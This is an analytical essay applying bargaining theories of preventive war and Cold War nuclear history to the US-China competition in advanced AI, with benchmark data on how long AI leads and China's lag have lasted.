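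A short lead therefore reassures the laggard only if the leader cannot or will not fight at its peak. If war costs each side more than 0.8 a year, as it might if both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, even the leader at its peak would lose by fighting, so neither side attacks. The leader's costs matter more than the laggard's. If war would cost A more than 0.8 but B only 0.2, A would not attack at its peak, and B could safely wait for the lead to pass. If A's lead were permanent, its reluctance to fight would not reassure B in the same way, because B would worry about the terms of peace.

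Burdette and Demelash reach a similar ranking by different means. They judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from getting one.

Fear of a first strike can make the problem worse. Fearon shows that no peaceful division will hold if the advantage of striking first, measured as a difference in the chance of victory, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell regards this as another shift in power, because a state that negotiates gives its enemy the chance to strike first.

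### Who keeps the savings from peace

The example assumes that whichever state is about to gain strength takes everything that peace saves, leaving the other with only what it could get by fighting. Powell instead asks when war is unavoidable even if the rising state is as generous as it can credibly be. He concludes that bargaining must fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole value in dispute minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

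The same numbers no longer lead to war under this stricter test. After a permanent shift, A could get 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a year by fighting, so it can credibly promise B at most 0.4 a year. Getting the whole prize this year and 0.4 in every later year would be worth 4.6 to B, more than the 3 it would get from war. B's chance of victory would have to fall by about 0.48, from 0.5 to almost nothing, before A could no longer make a credible offer that B preferred to war. A leader at the peak of a short lead would also have reason not to attack, since B could credibly offer it 7.3, compared with the 6 it would get from war.

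The example shows that an expiring lead can make war rational, not that war must follow. Much depends on whether the rising state will settle for less than it could extract. Governments may doubt that it will, especially if the shift in power is sudden and large. Powell's result is the basis for the common claim that only large, rapid shifts in power cause preventive war.

Krainin (2015) qualifies that claim. Using a similar bargaining model, he finds that a fairly slow shift can also cause preventive war if it persists, and that the war may come only after a delay. In a second illustration, war costs each side only 0.05 a year, δ is 0.98, and the two sides again start with even chances of winning. A shift in a single year would then have to exceed about 0.11 to make war unavoidable. Suppose instead that the rising state's chance of winning grows by only 0.08 a year, but for five years, reaching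 0.9. It could then secure 0.85 of the prize every year by fighting. Discounted to the present, that is worth about 77 percent of the prize's total value. The declining state can secure 45 percent by fighting now. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so peace cannot last the full five years, although the calculation does not show in which year it ends.

Steady improvement in AI can be dangerous even if no single model changes the balance of power much. A compounding lead might grow in small steps until the leader can no longer compensate the laggard for it. A transient lead avoids this problem because the laggard stops losing power.

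### How short a lead has to be

In the worked example, B compares a single gain before A's lead with its losses during the lead. Before the lead arrives, A can give B the whole prize instead of the 0.3 that war is worth, a gain of 0.7. B then loses 0.3 in each year of A's lead. If A stays peaceful, B waits out a lead of one or two years but attacks if the lead will last three.

A "year" in the model stands for the time A has to compensate B before the balance shifts. If B had only a month's warning, A could hand over at most one month's worth of the prize, and a lead of three months would be enough to make B attack. A six-month lead could therefore be short enough for peace if both sides saw it coming a year ahead, but too long if it arrived almost without notice. This dependence on the length of a period is a weakness, because the model does not determine how often real governments can renegotiate.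 But it also suggests that the length of a lead may matter less by itself than in relation to the warning before it.

### Bargaining over power itself

So far the two states have divided the prize and taken the coming shift in power as fixed. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that fears attack would not give up some of its future strength. In his basic model, the states negotiate over both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. War then never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state makes its promise believable by giving up capabilities now, because it will then lack the strength to break that promise.

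States sometimes bargain like this. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 would have improved the Soviet Union's bargaining position once operational, and the superpowers avoided a direct conflict by negotiating over the missiles themselves. Other states have created demilitarised zones or pulled troops back from a border. France tried this on 30 July 1914, when it ordered its forces to withdraw ten kilometres from the German frontier, but war still began within days.

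Chadefaux also finds that this kind of bargaining can fail when the two states value the future differently, when third parties or domestic politics get in the way, or when the sources of power are hard to exchange. The last looks like a serious obstacle for AI. A leader could export chips, limit its own computing power or hand over a trained model, but it cannot give up what its researchers have learned about training the next one. Sharing the model could also give the laggard's armed forces a new capability, so a leader that distrusted the laggard might see the concession as dangerous.

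A rising state might also decide not to build up its strength. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes his finding with Alexandre Debs that peace always prevails if rivals can see a state's military investments perfectly, because the state expects that investing would provoke an attack and so doesn't invest.

### When racing costs more than fighting

The models above also assume that keeping up with a rival costs nothing. Powell argues that when it does cost something, a state may prefer war even if it could deter its rival forever and no sudden shift in power is coming. This can happen if paying for deterrence every year costs more than one attempt to remove the threat. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the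 government might have to consider whether to start a war itself at the best moment.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), a draft paper, focuses on the cost of racing. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms do not wear out. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least some fixed multiple of the defender's arms. If it needs twice as many, two equal states each build two units and stop, since a state that secretly built a third would have only one and a half times its rival's force. If it needs only one and a half times as many, they stop at three units each. As the multiple approaches one, the states build more units before stopping, and at one they never stop.

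In a second version, where attacking only improves a state's odds of winning, equal states either build up arms to a stable level or fight at the outset. They fight if the build-up would cost so much that they prefer an immediate war at even odds. War is more likely when weapons favour the attacker or when the states place a high value on conquest. Poor monitoring raises the level of arms they need for stability, because each side can build more before the other notices.

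Huntington expected war to become less likely as an arms race continued. Fearon's results only partly support this. In the simplest version of his model, with equal states, earlier departures from the expected build-up are more dangerous. But if one state can build faster than the other, both may arm at first without any risk of war, and the danger begins later. Fearon thinks races between unequal rivals may have some tendency to become more dangerous as they continue. In his numerical examples, when a state that wants conquest faces one that wants only security, by far the most likely result is a short race that ends peacefully.

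Arms in Fearon's model never become obsolete, whereas Huntington's argument depends on new weapons replacing old ones. If a new weapon made both stockpiles worthless, the two states would presumably have to pay to build up to stability again. Whether they would rather keep paying or fight would depend on how much each round cost. Huntington thought that innovation cost little, which would favour peace, but the later figures on military research spending make this less certain.

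### Wars that settle nothing, other rivals and domestic politics

The worked example gives the winner of a war the whole prize for ever, but few attacks on an AI project would be so decisive. In the example, B's costs of war total 2, or two full years of the prize. If an attack only delayed A's permanent lead by a year, B would keep its 0.3 for one more year, which is worth 0.27 today. B would not fight a major war for that, though it might try sabotage if the operation cost less than 0.27 after allowing for the chance of failure and retaliation.

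The model also contains only two states. With several competitors, an attack on the leader might mostly benefit a third state that stayed out of the fighting. B might then prefer that another state attack, or decide that weakening itself in a war would be worse than falling behind A. But Chadefaux finds that bargaining over power, which prevents war between two players in his basic model, can fail when there are more.

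States also contain groups with competing interests. Powell describes a ruling group that would lose from war in terms of the country's resources, but would be more likely to stay in office if it fought and won. It may reject a settlement that would leave the country better off, because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to share the gains with it later. Such a government could be especially tempted to fight during a short-lived lead in AI, when its chance of victory is highest.

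The historical evidence that preventive motives cause wars by themselves is fairly weak. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but doubts that this logic was enough to produce the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war, and other causes, such as uncertainty about each side's resolve, probably helped cause it. Statistical tests are difficult too. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that the theory concerns what leaders expect the balance of power to become, so testing it requires a measure of those expectations, not just data on the power states actually had.

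## Whether a leader would attack before its lead expires

In the bargaining model, a state that knows its lead is temporary attacks when the lead peaks if the expected losses from war are low enough, and otherwise holds back. The best-documented real case is the United States after 1945, which had first a monopoly on atomic weapons and then a shrinking superiority in them. Its officials discussed preventive war for almost ten years but never started one.

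### The atomic monopoly and after, 1945–1954

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said the monopoly might last up to twenty years, while many of the project's scientists expected three to five. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. So throughout the monopoly, most officials believed it would last years longer and felt little need to hurry.

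Some people wanted the United States to use its early lead in atomic weapons to attack or threaten other countries. According to the historian Gentile, after the Second World War the idea of striking an enemy once it seemed able to threaten the United States from the air became widespread, but supporters often spoke of it cryptically because striking first offended an American ideal. Groves wrote more bluntly in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

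The Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs and better means of delivering them. In early 1950 the State Department's Paul Nitze led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that estimated the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage in a surprise attack. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a book on Nitze, he thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. He still recommended a large military build-up instead of an attack. A leader whose advantage is shrinking can try to extend it by spending more, as the United States did.

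The argument became public in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, then told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. President Truman said on the radio on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of free countries.

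Marc Trachtenberg (1988), in *A "Wasting Asset"*, argued that thinking about preventive war had reached much further into the government than historians had assumed. He also found that the changing military balance affected policy without causing a war with the Soviet Union. In late 1950 and 1951, American forces were weak and the administration was anxious to avoid escalation. By 1953, rearmament had made the United States much stronger, and its leaders were more willing to widen the war in Korea.

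American officials last seriously debated preventive war in 1953 and 1954, as the Soviet Union began testing thermonuclear weapons. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the government consider deliberately starting a war before those weapons became a real menace. President Eisenhower had raised the possibility himself in his 1953 letter on the cost of permanent readiness, but in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

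Both presidents had practical as well as moral reasons to refuse. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and that year's war plan assumed the same. NSC-68 made a similar judgement, adding that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after the first blow and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Eisenhower doubted that even a victory would be worth having. He asked his senior officers what they would do with a ruined and starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

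The United States thus had few bombs during its monopoly, and by the time it had many, the Soviet Union had some too. This fits Huntington's point that slow production wastes an inventor's head start. It also makes it hard to tell why the United States did not attack. A small arsenal can explain restraint in 1947. By 1953 the arsenal was large, but the likely damage to Europe, and increasingly to the United States itself, can explain restraint instead. Moral objections were present throughout. No American president had to decide whether to start a preventive war while he had a large arsenal, a rival that could not retaliate and good reason to think an attack would work, so nobody knows whether moral objections alone would have prevented one.

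### Plans against China's nuclear programme

The United States considered force again when China approached its first bomb, and this time it drew up plans. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the episode from declassified documents. President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be among the worst events of the 1960s. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security assistant, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and that the government should be ready to act. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the few Chinese facilities.

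That April, the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage and a naval blockade to conventional air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who was not a cautious officer, wrote in the covering memorandum that overt force was unrealistic. Even if it made China sign a nuclear test ban treaty, China might not keep to it, and an American attack could bring retaliation and escalation. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might prevent escalation and lead China to surrender quickly. But the Soviet Union wouldn't cooperate. When Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow in July, Khrushchev replied that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

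Officials kept looking for other ways. In September they discussed a commando raid with General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without losing the aircraft. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. Even so, the CIA and Taiwan set up a group to study such attacks. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

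American intelligence was also wrong about the targets. Analysts believed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium and that Baotou housed a plutonium reactor. But China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, so a successful raid on the supposed reactor at Baotou would have left the enrichment plant standing. American officials judged that the Lanzhou plant had room for fewer than half of the compressor stages it would need to make weapons-grade material, when the plant was only months away from producing enough for a bomb.

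A change in officials' view of the danger may have mattered as much as these obstacles. By October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in a study that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. Because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, China would probably keep its bomb to deter attacks on its own territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives the study much of the credit for averting an American attack and notes that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it well. The title overstates the study's influence. According to Burr and Richelson, Kennedy probably never saw it, and Bundy remained attracted to force after it appeared. By the summer of 1964 President Johnson faced an election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviet Union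 was still unresponsive. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Bundy later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and historians still disagree about what Kennedy would have done. The documents at least show that a government with overwhelming superiority asked for military plans against a rival's project and found none it trusted. But the United States was not about to lose its lead, since a few Chinese bombs would have reduced its freedom to threaten China but would have left it far stronger in every other respect. An AI leader that expected its rival to catch up would have more to lose.

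### How often states use such windows

Both American cases ended without an attack. Lebow (1984), in *Windows of Opportunity*, argued that states often let a temporary advantage pass. In 1905, for example, Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution, so it could have done little to help its ally France, yet Germany did not attack. Germany went to war nine years later, when Russia had largely recovered.

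Other scholars think that windows are a major cause of war. Stephen Van Evera (1999), in *Causes of War*, argues that they also cause war indirectly. A state that expects to decline may take greater risks in a crisis, or cut negotiations short because waiting would weaken its position. He adds that political leaders often see windows that don't exist, which would make the real balance of power a poor guide to their behaviour. Dale Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, argues that major wars usually start when a state with military superiority becomes convinced that it faces a deep decline it cannot avoid.

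These scholars count different things as evidence. Lebow relies on occasions when a state could have attacked but did not. Copeland starts mostly from major wars and severe crises and searches the records for signs that leaders feared decline. Van Evera also treats greater risk-taking in a crisis as support for the theory, so the American shift in Korea between 1951 and 1953 would count in his favour even though no preventive war followed.

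Much of the disagreement arises because Copeland asks what caused major wars, while Lebow asks how often windows led to them. Suppose forty windows opened in a century and two of them led to the century's only major wars. Copeland would be right that fear of decline lay behind every major war, and Lebow would be right that states let 95 percent of windows pass. Lebow's kind of evidence is more useful for judging whether the holder of an AI lead will attack, because it includes the windows that did not lead to war. But an analyst can identify a window in hindsight that leaders at the time never noticed, and a state's failure to use an opportunity it did not see tells us little about its restraint.

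Copeland expects a state to fear decline most when it is ahead in military power but behind in the economic strength and resources that produce future power, because it then has little hope of recovering. An American lead in AI models does not fit this description, because the United States also has several times as much computing power as China. An American government that lost the lead could therefore reasonably expect to regain it. China would fit the description better if it took the lead in models while still short of chips, and it might then be more tempted to use its advantage quickly.

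### Preserving a monopoly on AGI

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They do not try to predict whether AGI will arrive, and ask instead what rapid progress towards it would do to relations between states. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes. They are:

1. the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect;
2. how effective the different preventive strategies would be;
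3. what those strategies would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the fear that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The first two variables could easily conflict. A state might expect a very large shift in power and still do nothing because it had no attack that would stop the shift. The danger is greatest when all four variables favor an attack, with leaders expecting to lose power irrevocably to an enemy bent on their destruction and believing they can prevent this by force without setting off a general war.

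Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios of preventive action and found that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The first version of their paper compares the likelihood of preventive *war* in these two situations and describes the scenarios as wars. The later version, retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks* and describes the scenarios as preventive military action. In both versions, the judgement of low probability refers to war, so a reader of the later one could accept it and still think that a leader might well carry out a limited strike.

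The difference between preserving and preventing has a plausible explanation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would fight a preventive war over superintelligent AI, partly because policymakers have no experience of it and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief goes away once a state has its own AGI, because its leaders have seen what the system can do and can picture what it would do for their rival. The laggard's leaders may have only reports to go on. But the paper's other two objections also apply to the leading state. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

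*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes nearly the opposite prediction, that states will disable a rival's project before the rival gains a monopoly. It calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Part of the disagreement arises because *Superintelligence Strategy* considers any action that disables a project, including actions far short of war, while the low estimate from Burdette and Demelash is for war itself. The two sources still disagree about whether the state that fears a monopoly or the state that has one is more likely to attack.

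The finding seems to depend on how long the monopoly would last. Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the winner's advantage will be "overwhelming and enduring". These arguments apply less clearly to a monopoly that would end in six months whatever its holder did.

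Suppose A reaches AGI six months before B, and each needs two years to re-equip its armed forces with it at a steady pace. When A has finished, B will be three-quarters done. If A's sabotage delays B's project by six months, B will be half done. A would have to delay B by eighteen months to face a rival with no AGI-equipped forces. If re-equipping took only six months, A would have that advantage without attacking. So if adoption is slow, a short monopoly is worth little and a minor attack adds little to it. Clark also argues that slow diffusion lowers the risk because states feel they have time to catch up.

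A leader's motive to preserve its monopoly seems strongest when its lead is fragile but would become permanent if it lasted slightly longer. Delaying rivals by a few months could then be very valuable. If the lead is purely transient, the leader has to keep attacking to keep its monopoly and loses something with each attack, and if the lead is already secure, it has no need to attack. The finding therefore applies less to ordinary short leads than to those the leader believes it can make last.

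The leader would also have to know that it had a monopoly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so the stages before and after one state has it could blur together. It also recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report asks officials to consider measures including espionage, cyber operations and strikes on Chinese data centres, and to weigh the risk of a general war. Press coverage concentrated on the strikes. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, says that the proposal drew wide criticism as reckless. As in 1963, considering an attack is far short of deciding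 on one, but the idea has entered the American policy debate while the United States is still ahead.

### Which restraints an AI leader would share

Fear of the consequences would restrain an AI leader at least as much as it restrained Truman. The Soviet Union could not reach the United States with an atomic bomb in 1947, but China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities, which makes bombing a rival's data centres very dangerous. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, and there is less reason from history to expect a leader to refrain from it. Kennedy's interest in an anonymous aeroplane suggests that a leader who is unwilling to attack openly may still be drawn to an attack that nobody can trace.

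American leaders also doubted that an attack would succeed, and a state leading in AI would have similar doubts. Its intelligence services might misjudge which site mattered, as the CIA did at Baotou, and trained models are easier to copy and move than a uranium plant. Burdette and Demelash propose building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make attacks harder still, which would give the leader less reason to strike a laggard that built them. Doubt would discourage cyber sabotage less, because sabotage takes few enough resources to be worth trying even when it will probably fail.

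Norms against preventive attack are harder to carry over from the early nuclear era to AI. Truman and the drafters of NSC-68 objected to an unprovoked attack that would have killed enormous numbers of people. That objection would apply less strongly to a missile strike on a data centre in a Chinese or American city, because fewer people would die, and it would hardly apply to corrupting a training run. Governments already spy on each other's computer networks in peacetime, and some might see sabotage as a small further step.

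Of the restraints on the United States during its nuclear monopoly, an AI leader is least likely to share the small arsenal. The United States took years to build enough bombs to matter, and it lost its monopoly in that time. A state that trains a powerful model can run many copies at once, limited mainly by its computing power, and could use them for cyberattacks long before it had re-equipped an army. As CNAS points out, AGI would not turn into power automatically, and the conversion could fail. Still, a leader with a usable cyber weapon and a rival six months behind would be in a position that no American president was in between 1945 and 1949.

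An AI leader could rely on Robert Johnson's argument only if it believed it could live with a rival that had caught up. The United States accepted a Chinese bomb because it expected to remain much stronger afterwards. An AI leader could similarly accept parity if it expected a fair chance in the next round of competition, but not if it thought the next system would decide the competition for good.

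## How long leads in AI have lasted

An AI leader that expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it quickly, so it matters whether earlier leaders lost theirs. Developers have sold or given away powerful language models since 2023, and outsiders run the same tests on them, so it is possible to estimate how long each lead lasted.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that compares models by combining their results on more than 50 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems in subjects such as coding and mathematics. No single benchmark would work for long, because the best models eventually solve almost all of it. The index therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025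 fixed at 150. Its GPT-4 from March 2023 scores about 126.

### How often the top place changes hands

GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led in turn. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none led for a hundred days.

But the seven-week figure makes leads look shorter than they were, because OpenAI often replaced its own model in first place. In the data that Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes in the top model also changed which company was in first place. After GPT-4's spell in first place, the median completed spell for a company was about eleven weeks. OpenAI had three spells of six or seven months and led for about 80 percent of the time from February 2024 to June 2026. The first four times another company passed it, OpenAI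 regained the lead within three months. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, shows 12 changes of leading company, presumably because it includes later models.

Many of the changes in first place were also small. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 162.5 points against 161.7, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about three points either way. Only two of the 17 models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, raised the record by more than four points. They were released in September and December 2024 and were among the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If only an advance like the Dreadnought counts as a new weapon, the index shows roughly one in three and a half years, followed by a long series of improved versions.

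### The lead has not passed between states

The lead never passed from one state to another, and the United States was still ahead of China after each of the 17 changes in the lead. This matters more than changes between companies, because companies don't fight wars. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every record-setting model since 2023, and its later data show the same up to September 2026. (It listed Google DeepMind, which set a few of the records, as both American and British.)

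Over the same period, up to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American models, with a range of four to fourteen months. This estimate is based on the age, on a given day, of the American record-holder that the best Chinese model had matched. The later data also allow a more direct measure of the lag, the time a Chinese model took to reach each American record.

| American record | Released | Score | First Chinese model to reach it | Released | Lag in months |
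|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3 Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

These six lags average a little over seven months. The next record, GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6 in March 2026, still stood almost six months later, although Kimi K3 came within about a point of it. The lags may have shortened since 2025, but the data are too imprecise to tell. The record rises by a little over one point a month, so an error of two or three points in a score can change a lag by two months or more.

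The arrival of reasoning models came closest to the fresh start that Huntington expected a new weapon to bring, but it looks like only a partial one. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini. R1 scored higher than o1-mini and three points below o1, which was then a month old. But China did not move ahead, and Chinese developers needed more than nine months to reach the level of o3. The better historical comparison is probably the Dreadnought race, in which Germany came closer to Britain after the restart but never passed it.

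China is only about seven months behind the United States in AI, but it has been behind for more than three years. In the bargaining model, a laggard has a reason to wait out a one-year lead and a reason to attack before a permanent one. So far the American lead has been more like the permanent one. If China has had little reason to attack, that is probably because seven months of progress in AI has not yet much changed who would win a war, rather than because China keeps retaking the lead. The United States also has little reason, on this record, to rush to use its lead before it expires, since the lead has lasted so far.

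### Why estimates of the lag differ

Other measurements of the lag range from a few weeks to eight months, mostly because they compare different things. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this roughly compares the two countries. From January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind.

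A four-month lag is probably near the bottom of the plausible range. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. They also found an average gap of eight points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at its current rate of 14 points a year.

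In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. The US government has an interest in the answer, but the index gives nearly the same result. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. However, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, was a better Chinese model, and on the index it was only about six and a half months behind. Testing a single company's model can therefore overstate how far behind its country is.

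Different abilities also have different lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 did better than its Chinese rival GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading American models, and could not manage the hardest attacks on Chrome's software. Both findings can be right, because American models improved a great deal in those four to seven months.

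Some results suggest there is hardly any lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that in Moonshot AI's own published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But Moonshot AI chose those benchmarks, and Kimi K3 scored almost four points lower on the broader index. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's annual review of AI also found that the performance gap has largely closed. However, scores can look close on tests that both countries' models have nearly mastered, even if the lag is several months.

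Public benchmarks might also make the laggard look better than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Edwards and Emberson think open-weight developers may do more of this. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months on public tests would be closer to eight. But this correction could be too large, because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

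Five to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of China's lag in the best public models during 2026. The lag could be longer for some military uses, including cyberattack.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time, and a given amount of time is worth more when progress is faster. Suppose A's ability doubles every T months and B follows the same path L months behind. A's ability is then

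2^(L/T)

times B's. One ability that researchers track in this way is the length of task a model can complete by itself, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Globaia gives a doubling time of about four months. With T = 4, a four-month lag means A can complete tasks twice as long as B can, and a seven-month lag means about 3.4 times as long.

A shorter doubling time widens the gap even if the lag stays the same. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months. At that rate, a seven-month lag gives the leader an advantage of only about 1.8 times. The gap can even grow while the lag shrinks. AISI's estimates of the cyber lag fell from a midpoint of eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. Assuming the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to four over the same period, the leader's advantage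 would have risen from 2 times to about 2.6 times.

The index shows the same effect, even though its scores have not been doubling. The highest score on it rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. A seven-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of about three and a half points and now means a gap of about eight.

If neither T nor L changes, the ratio stays constant but the difference still grows. Suppose A's systems can complete 16-hour tasks and B's can complete 8-hour ones. Four months later the figures are 32 and 16, so the difference has grown from 8 hours to 16. Whether this matters to a government depends on what it wants the systems for. If a particular cyberattack takes 24 hours of skilled work, A will be able to carry it out four months before B, however fast both are improving. The lag is therefore the right measure of the window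 for any single ability. The ratio matters more when extra ability keeps being useful, as it might when two states search each other's networks for weaknesses. Neither number measures military power directly, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a real example, using a different index from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. An official in Beijing could read the first comparison as near equality, and an official in Washington could read the second as a comfortable lead.

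### Testing Huntington's premises on AI

Huntington's argument holds only if new weapons make old ones obsolete, rivals invent them at nearly the same time, and production is slow. AI partly meets each condition.

Models become outdated quickly. GPT-5 was the best in the world in August 2025, and less than a year later anyone could download Kimi K3, which scored seven points higher. But the chips and data centres that developers used for the old model can also train and run the new one. When a new battleship made a navy's fleet less valuable, the navy still had its shipyards. An AI leader keeps more than that, because its computing power is comparable to both the shipyards and much of the fleet. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, so it keeps a large advantage each time a new model replaces an old one.

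Lags of five to nine months in AI are shorter than the thirteen months between the first French and British ironclads, or the ten months that Huntington counted between the American and Soviet hydrogen weapons. Knowledge can spread between AI developers through published research and staff who change employers. A rival can also steal a model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of another company's model.

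How the laggard keeps up affects whether it can ever win a round. Huntington expected separate laboratories to reach the same answer independently, in which case either side might get there first. A laggard that relies on distillation can follow closely, but it can't copy the leader's model until that model exists. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattack. Copying may reproduce a model's ordinary responses better than skills that customers rarely see. A leader could also lengthen the lag by keeping its best models private, though it would lose sales. Short lags alone don't show whether Chinese developers mostly invent independently, in which case the lead could change hands in a later round, or mostly copy, in which case China could stay close behind indefinitely without ever getting in front.

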